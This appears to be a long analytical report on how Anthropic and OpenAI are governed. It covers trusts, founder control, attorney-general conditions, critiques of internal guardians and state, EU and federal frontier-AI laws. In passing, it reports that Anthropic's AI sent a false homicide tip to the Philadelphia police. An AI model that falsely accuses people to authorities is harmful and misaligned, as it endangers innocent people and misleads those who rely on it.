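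Even the trust's four-seat majority may depend on the founders. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-edited summary of news coverage, the trust chooses three directors by itself and shareholders choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This account fits thezvi's remark that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others.

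Suppose the trustees wanted to replace the chief executive for releasing a dangerous model. If their three directors voted for dismissal and the three the founders elected voted against it, the seventh director would decide. If this director sided with the founders, the trustees could not simply appoint someone else and would have to persuade that director or the nominating committee.

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has power over the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder and executive, on its nominating committee, The Standard reported. This makes the committee easier for the founders to control and lets Amodei help choose the directors who will supervise her. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose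 members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

If the chief executive can break ties, an empty board seat would weaken the trust further, because that seat's influence would pass to the person the trustees are supposed to oversee. Under the certificate in force in early October 2026, the chief executive had that power unless he had a conflict of interest. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the board had six members and could split evenly.

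Few people can hold the trustees to their duties. The trust agreement allows enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this provision from a 2023 account by lawyers who worked on the trust. The trustees may therefore have to override the interests of the same people who can sue them, while a member of the public who thinks they have neglected humanity cannot sue.

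### Who can overrule the trust

A body that protects a company's mission is secure only if its powers are hard to change. Public accounts disagree about Anthropic's rule for changing those powers, partly because they describe the company at different times.

The lawyers' account, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), explained that a supermajority of shareholders (some fraction well above half) could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders from the trustees. The required fraction would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful, making the trust harder to undo. Fortune (June 2026) still described a structure that a supermajority of investors could end.

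The certificate of incorporation had no provision for shareholders to override the trust when loops examined it in October. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. So loops inferred that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can do so if they act together with the employees, who would use their Class E shares. Anthropic gives employees these shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker likewise found that changes to the structure would need substantial agreement among several groups.

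If thezvi is right, outside investors alone can no longer remove the trust, and the rule protects it much better from them than from Anthropic's own leaders. Neither the prospectus's cover page nor thezvi's summary of his main findings includes the majority required. If half the Class E votes were enough, a modest number of early employees with large pledges might be able to decide the vote, whereas a 90% threshold would let a small group of dissenters block removal.

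Allocating votes by charitable pledges is one answer to the problem of superstakeholders. An employee who has pledged shares to charity gains less personally when the share price rises, so she may be more willing to put safety first. But she may also want the price to rise so that her charity gets more. And the employees with the most votes will tend to be those with the most shares to pledge, who have probably worked with the founders longest.

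### What happens when the founders leave

Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. According to Libnanews, if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders would therefore keep control for about a year and a half after their number fell below three. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, could also end their control.

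Public shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would split into three groups, with one elected each year, so a hostile investor who won over the other shareholders would need several years to replace all the shareholder-elected directors. The employees' Class E shares would expire along with Class F. The trust's share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

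Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard. But they would owe their seats to someone who did not care whether they followed those provisions.

So nobody can predict when the trust will have its greatest power. The founders were still working together in 2026, and three of them could keep the Class F share in effect for decades. If the most consequential decisions about AI come in the next few years, the founders will make them, with the trustees mostly watching and advising.

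### OpenAI's path from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and must use its assets for its charitable purpose. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

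OpenAI later wanted to drop the caps so it could offer investors ordinary shares. Its first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But a charity's directors cannot simply give away its assets or its control over them, and state attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable property. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reviewed the plan for more than a year. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, ran his own investigation.

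OpenAI revised the plan, and both officials let it go ahead in October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the change. The commercial business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so other shareholders could outvote it in an ordinary election. Its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove every director, which Stokel-Walker traces to the memorandum of understanding OpenAI signed with Bonta. On paper, this right is stronger than that of Anthropic's trust, which covers four of seven seats and may not fully cover one of those.

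Anthropic's trustees hold a share that pays nothing, whereas the Foundation gets richer as OpenAI's value rises. The Foundation's large stake gives it money for charitable work and a reason to watch the company closely, but also means that delaying a product could reduce its wealth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

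### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. This rule is stricter than the usual duty of a PBC's board to balance competing interests. If a new model would earn billions of dollars but carried a serious risk of helping someone build a weapon, an ordinary PBC board could weigh the revenue against the risk, while OpenAI's board is supposed to ignore the revenue.

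The rule's reach depends on what counts as safety and security. A model that could help with a cyberattack clearly counts, but a chatbot whose warm manner leads people to see less of their friends may not, because the board could treat that as a matter of product design and go back to balancing competing interests. The strict rule is therefore likely to do more to prevent catastrophe than to protect flourishing.

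The attorneys general also secured promises about who supervises the company and what they would hear about it:

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, and one of them must be the committee's chair.
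- Members of the nonprofit's board meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year to discuss progress on the mission, and senior people from the company do so every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before any restriction of its governance rights, so that the officials can review the change before it happens.
- The company must share its programming interfaces and related tools with the nonprofit, and provide operational support and access to employees.

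The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the committee's powers. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, a Delaware radio station's copy of the official statement, gives the rules on directors and support. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* describes the two reporting duties. Both officials said they had relied on these conditions in deciding not to object, and both reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arose.

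Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the safety committee's powers "silver linings". His praise is somewhat more credible because he had wanted the officials to block the deal.

### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI can release an ordinary new model without approval from the Foundation or its safety committee. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

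The safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a substantial power, because the committee doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. But its approval isn't required, so a release goes ahead if the committee is too busy, badly informed or divided to stop it. If approval were required, those failings would delay the release instead.

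Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Together they appear to meet the October deadline for having two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's position is a sensible compromise because he can hear what the company's directors discuss without becoming responsible for its profits.

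Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation's board considers whether to remove the company's directors, some of its members are judging themselves. But directors who sit on both boards know the business well, and a completely separate board might depend on whatever executives chose to tell it. The attorneys general settled for a minimum of two outsiders, which is enough to raise an objection but not to form a majority.

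It is harder to tell who makes the equivalent decision at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board about releasing a powerful model. Both companies therefore leave a great deal to their executives for ordinary launches, though OpenAI's structure at least names a committee outside the company's board that can block a launch.

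### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Technology founders often keep control of their companies after selling shares to the public. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, has since listed with power concentrated in Musk's hands.

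At these companies, the founders can choose to give up profit for the public good, but if they don't, no separate body can choose the board. Anthropic's founders have much the same power over general votes, but seven people share it, and a trust chooses directors alongside them. OpenAI has no founder with a controlling vote, and the Foundation can replace its entire board, including Altman.

Companies insulated from investors do not seem to perform badly. Ritter found that technology companies with multiple classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms. But the results suggest that investors will accept weak voting rights in a company they expect to grow, and Anthropic's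 listing is further evidence that they will.

Insulating a company from its shareholders can also protect it from those who want it to do less harm. Activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported. Meta's case complicates the argument that investors are the main threat to the public interest, and Anthropic's structure would allow the same thing. A shareholder proposal to study whether Claude makes people lonelier would normally fail without the founders' support, even if almost every other investor voted for it.

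### How the two companies answer the five questions

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in who can demand answers from them. OpenAI must regularly explain itself to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose job includes protecting charitable property. Anthropic has no equivalent obligation because it has never been a charity. Its trustees choose their own successors, and its founders and employees chose to work there, so everyone with real power over the company got it from the company or from one another. In Grant and Keohane's terms, OpenAI has a small element of the participation model, since voters elect both attorneys general, while Anthropic asks the public to trust people who act on the public's behalf.

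OpenAI also has the clearer standard for safety decisions, because its directors aren't allowed to weigh safety against revenue. Anthropic's directors must balance the two, and its prospectus doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Outside safety and security, both boards must balance competing interests, and neither mission includes a way to tell whether the company has failed to benefit humanity.

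Outsiders know more about Anthropic than they did before its listing, because a public company has to publish its accounts, main risks and important contracts. In its October 2026 filings, Anthropic revealed much about its founders and suppliers but less about how its executives make safety decisions. OpenAI's regular meetings with the attorneys general could cover such decisions, but the public does not attend them. Aprill said of OpenAI that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to disclose so little.

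OpenAI faces a wider range of consequences than Anthropic. The Foundation can dismiss any director, the safety committee can stop a particular model, and the attorneys general can go to court over a broken condition. Anthropic's trustees can only change directors. Changing directors is a blunt response to a single bad decision about a model, and it might take effect after the model was public. The threat of removing directors could still influence executives beforehand if they believed the trustees would carry it out.

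The two companies' arrangements are more evenly matched on durability. Anthropic's trust has no expiry date and should gain power when the founders leave, but until then the founders and employees may be able to overrule it. OpenAI's arrangement depends heavily on conditions that the company could change only with the consent of the attorneys general. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune in June 2026 that he would not be surprised if the company asked for such a change to make its stock market listing easier. Future attorneys general may care less about the agreement than the people who negotiated it did.

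## The case that guardians inside the company fail

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on guardians who choose their own successors. Most critics expect these guardians to do too little, because a company that needs money, computers and researchers will give in to whoever supplies them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that danger but add that guardians may also do too much.

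Fried and Reiter start from incentives. A company can pay its managers a bonus for higher profit because profit can be measured, but nobody can write a similar contract for benefiting humanity. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, the guardians have only their own judgement to keep them to the mission. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Such guardians might neglect the mission or pursue a private version of it in a way that greatly harms everyone else.

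Guardians exist to give up profit when the mission requires it, so harm to investors does not by itself show that they have failed. Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" for a worse outcome, in which guardians harm investors and also defeat the mission as the guardians understand it. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission could conflict sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their view, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have suffered this outcome. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

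### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli licence

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control. Unilever appointed the subsidiary's chief executive and ran its finances and operations. An independent board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Nine of the board's eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

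The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The independent directors say that in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever gave way.

The public conflict concerned Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to stop those sales. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan how to end distribution in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

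On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the independent directors told NBC that the announcement did not reflect their position. At least six American states with laws against boycotts of Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares.

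Zinger, the licensee whose sales the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the disputed territory, under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024.

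By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which it did in December 2025. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the independent directors' service, which removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

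### How much the Ben & Jerry's case proves

The divestments and lawsuits clearly resulted from the directors' decision, but the total cost to investors is uncertain. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value soon after the announcement. Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the news report they cite gives rising commodity prices as the cause. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but more causes unrelated to the decision could have contributed over that longer period.

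The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is better supported, because Zinger can now sell the ice cream indefinitely. They did win something for Palestinian farmers, since Unilever later promised to spend $2 million a year on the almonds for at least ten years, though the directors say it broke that promise.

Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was never part of the mission. The merger agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which had mostly concerned sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to certain farming methods. The company's articles also described the mission as nonpartisan. But the articles referred to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which gave the directors some basis for their view. A mission to benefit all of humanity is even broader, so it would be less able to restrain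 a guardian with unusual ideas about what it requires.

The case can also support the opposite remedy, which is to give the mission more legal protection against a parent company that overrides it. Unilever defeated the directors because it kept control of the business, while they had authority only over its social mission. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article that discusses the company, calls for fiduciary-like obligations to protect wholly owned benefit corporations.

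### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: the chief executive, Sam Altman; the chair, Greg Brockman; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The board had full legal control of the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI had warned the subsidiary's investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

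On 17 November the directors other than Brockman told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Investors and senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.

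The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen as interim chief executive, signed it too. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman came back, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

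Fried and Reiter see the same two failures here as at Ben & Jerry's. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman kept his job while most of the directors lost theirs. Sutskever and Murati, whom they consider among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies. However, the investors here avoided the threatened loss, whereas Unilever's investors bore actual costs. It is also hard to say whether the departures made the world less safe, since researchers can still work on safety elsewhere.

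### Whether safety caused the firing

In its public explanation, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It did not accuse him of releasing anything dangerous.

News reports at the time described a deeper split over how fast OpenAI was selling its technology. Altman had also reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Other evidence supports the board's account. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, and Gioino reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. Personal tensions may also have contributed.

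Fried and Reiter say only that safety was apparently part of the reason the directors dismissed Altman, and they allow that the directors may simply have disliked him. They think the motive makes little difference because the damage followed either way. But the motive does matter to the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. If the directors dismissed Altman for misleading them, the later loss of safety researchers was a side effect, and their main failure was being unable to remove a chief executive they no longer trusted.

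The two explanations overlap, though. A dispute about candour may also be a dispute about safety, because directors can't judge whether a product is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

Whatever the motive, the episode shows guardians having too little power at least as much as it shows them doing too much. The directors had every legal right they needed, but within five days they lost to employees and a business partner who had no vote. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but as long as the company was growing, such directors might also have put up with a chief executive who misled them.

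Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's guardians to cause another crisis soon. The directors have changed since the last one, and Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current directors himself. Rivals have caught up, so the public would gain less if OpenAI alone slowed down, and the directors know that staff can leave. The longer-term risk remains because investors still have little power over the guardians. Under the 2025 structure, holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period, but the Foundation picks the replacements.

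### The kill switch at Anthropic

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic partly solved the problem with a rule that, before the company's listing, let a supermajority of stockholders end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They call it a kill switch and expect it to work mainly as a threat. Fried told Gioino that the guardians "can't go too far" because they don't want investors to throw them out.

They also expect investors not to use the switch in a real emergency. Investors would have their own reasons to fear a catastrophe, and would not want to face public anger or government intervention for removing the people trying to prevent one. Investors would be more likely to use the switch against guardians most people considered unreasonable.

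But people often disagree about what counts as an emergency. Suppose the trust's directors delay a model because they see a 5% chance that it will enable a serious attack, and investors put the chance at 0.1%. Investors will think the delay unreasonable, and the switch lets the people who are losing money settle the argument. A slow harm such as growing loneliness might never look like an emergency.

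Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch had objected to it on those grounds, saying that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

How easily shareholders could end the trust depended on the size of the supermajority required, which Anthropic did not disclose. In early 2026 each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company, or nearly 14% between them. If ending the trust had required 90% of the shares, the founders could have blocked it by themselves. At 75%, they would have needed allies holding about another 11%.

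A separate rule limited what the trust's directors could do alone. Certain board decisions required the support of either one particular investor-chosen director or at least 61% of the board. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors could block these decisions but could not pass them without another director's vote.

Investors appear to have lost their power to overrule the trust in the November 2026 listing. On thezvi's reading, that power now lies with the founders and employees. If so, Anthropic gave up the feature that Fried and Reiter thought made its arrangement safer for investors than OpenAI's. Outside investors would have to hope that the founders, who own large stakes themselves, would stop the trustees from doing anything ruinous.

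### Why formal control may not be enough

Fried and Reiter's evidence comes mainly from two crises. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, asks whether these structures could work in principle, and whether governments should encourage or require them. To pass his two tests, a structure must improve a company's decisions, and society must not lose more from reduced innovation than it gains in safety. He examines outside control, limits on profit and special legal forms, and doubts that any of them protects the public well.

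He objects to outside control because a seat on the board is only one kind of power. An investor who pays in instalments can withhold the next one, a technology company can restrict access to computing power, and a founder can leave with knowledge nobody else has. Even guardians who want exactly what the public wants may give in if the company would otherwise fail. This argument fits OpenAI's crisis well and is consistent with the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's account of superstakeholders.

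Weiss adds that good intentions don't make guardians good at the job. A company may release something harmful because of a conflict of interest, if its managers cared more about revenue, or a lack of competence, if they failed to see the danger. Outsiders may reduce the conflict but make the lack of competence worse, because they know less about the technology than the founders do. This seems a better argument for giving guardians expert staff and full access to information than for doing without them, since a founder who fully understands a danger may still stand to gain billions of dollars by ignoring it.

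### Why profit caps may misfire

OpenAI's caps on investors' returns, which it dropped in 2025, were supposed to weaken the motive to put profit first. Weiss gives two reasons to doubt that they could. First, many of the largest investors in AI are technology companies that want early access to new models or customers for their own products. Second, these investors can also profit from doing business with the AI company. For example, a cap on the returns from Google's shares in Anthropic would not limit what Google earns by selling Anthropic computing power.

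The other reason is that caps can make investors more cautious about money, which is different from being cautious about danger. Suppose an AI company can release its model now, which would make an investor's stake worth a certain $80 million. Or it can spend two more years on safety, after which the stake has an equal chance of being worth $300 million or $20 million. Without a cap, waiting is worth more on average:

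½ × $300 million + ½ × $20 million = $160 million

Now suppose a cap limits the investor's return to $100 million:

½ × $100 million + ½ × $20 million = $60 million

The cap takes away most of the reward for waiting, so an investor who cares only about the average return prefers to release now.

This invented example depends on safety being the financial gamble. If the early release were the gamble, with a small chance of enormous profit and a large chance of disaster, the same cap would make it less attractive. By Weiss's argument, then, a cap can push investors either toward safety or away from it. OpenAI's original cap, at 100 times the investment, would have mattered only after extraordinary success.

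### What special legal forms add

Weiss thinks fear of shareholder lawsuits gives companies little reason to choose an unusual legal form. The business judgment rule lets directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run. Companies can reduce the risk further by having investors agree not to sue. Investors in Silicon Valley seldom sue start-ups, because they would lose future deals if they became known for it.

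His argument works well for everyday decisions but less well for the sale of a company, when the directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse a high bid. It also addresses what directors are allowed to do, not what some legal provisions require of them. An ordinary board can put safety first one year and profit first the next, but OpenAI's board must consider only the mission when it decides safety and security issues.

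### Three companies and the Danish record

Two failures among three companies is weak evidence about guardians in general. If each such arrangement had only a one in five chance of failing, and the failures were independent, a group of three would still produce two or more failures about 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Ordinary boards, too, mishandle the firing of chief executives and make decisions that backfire. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted two decades before it broke down, and Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, perhaps indefinitely. They claim to have identified a serious risk, and two examples are enough to identify one.

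The European record is much longer. Fried and Reiter, citing Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), note that foundations control many successful Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The financial record McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe is good evidence that self-appointed boards need not become careless.

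Fried and Reiter reply that these foundations rarely have to choose between their mission and profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds medical research with the money it receives from the company. In the United States, the trust that controls about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey uses its income to support a school. Selling more chocolate helps Hershey's trustees do more for the pupils, whereas OpenAI's guardians may have to stop the company from selling something to do more for humanity. Other mission-controlled companies, such as Patagonia and Mozilla, avoid the problem by having no outside investors.

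This distinction is persuasive, so the Danish companies can't show how guardians would behave when a profitable product is dangerous. But it applies less clearly to OpenAI than Fried and Reiter's comparison suggests. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company pays for its charitable work, so its directors have some of the same reasons to want high profits as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this could make them less willing to sacrifice profit. If OpenAI comes to resemble a Danish company more closely, another crisis becomes less likely, but its guardians will also act more like an ordinary board.

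### Whether guardians scare off investors

Weiss fears that unusual structures will deter the money and talent that a responsible AI company needs. Anthropic's experience is hard to reconcile with this. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to its prospectus, which thezvi quotes. It still held $131.7 billion of that in cash and short-term investments. It had hired about 5,300 people by the end of September.

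Some of the largest sums came from the strategic investors that Weiss describes, who want more than a return on their shares. Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, and that Microsoft and Nvidia committed $5 billion and $10 billion in late 2025. All three sell computing power or chips to AI companies. The investors also put in this money before the listing, while the kill switch still protected them. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have raised more with an ordinary board, and a less successful start-up might find investors harder to persuade.

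Investors may also have accepted the trust because they didn't expect it to cost them anything. If so, Anthropic's fundraising answers Weiss's worry about capital but supports his doubt that guardians will change a company's decisions.

OpenAI's experience suggests that limiting investors' returns makes it harder to raise capital, and that guardians deter investors much less, at least while they leave the company free to grow. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investment company SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit structure. OpenAI removed the caps but not the nonprofit's control, and investors went on buying its shares.

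## The case for binding law and outside inspection

Investors tolerate overseers inside a company who leave it free to grow, which is one reason many people want someone outside the company to oversee it. On this view, a company will keep its promises only if it answers to someone whose power it did not grant and cannot take away, such as a regulator, an attorney general, or an inspector who reports to one of them.

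Legal power would solve several of the problems that make guardians ineffective. A trustee who wants to know whether a model is dangerous depends on what the company's staff choose to say, while a regulator can fine the company for withholding the answer. Employees can force out a board by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they have no such power over a state attorney general. A law can also bind every developer in a country, so a company that thinks it pointless to slow down alone would not fall behind its domestic rivals by obeying.

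The United States has mostly relied on the companies instead. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that President Trump has endorsed a basic framework under which AI companies regulate themselves and potentially each other. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". It is unclear what law a company would break by refusing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that neither the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI nor its export-control bureau has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents.

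### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three state legislatures have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three with federal proposals, finds that they share the same basic requirements. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

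California's law has been in force since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and developers there will have 72 hours to report. The state's attorney general will enforce the duties and can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

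Illinois has the same deadline and maximum penalty as New York, and it also requires independent audits of large developers. Its bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill listed the Illinois measure among the state statutes the federal bill would affect.

These laws make voluntary promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment, but now California's attorney general can take it to court. The company still writes the framework, however, and vague commitments will be easier to keep than precise ones. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

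The fines are also small for the companies they are meant to restrain. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The total fine could be larger if the state proved many violations, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety commitments might hurt it more than the fine.

Employees may matter more than fines because they often learn of a problem first. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. Both states also require developers to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

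### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate and stress-test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice finalised in July 2025 explains how a company can comply.

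These duties have applied since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

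The Commission can therefore stop a company from selling a model in Europe, which no official in California can do under SB 53. It has much less control over how the company uses the model internally. Mehta points out that tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime, although companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A model that helps design its successor could be dangerous long before it has any customers.

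### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered two versions of a federal law for frontier AI, and news reports often treat them as one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered safety rules as well as subjects such as job losses and AI education, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors then split it into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the safety rules, with substantial changes, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

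| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire a licensed inspector | The same developers | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
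| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, rising to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
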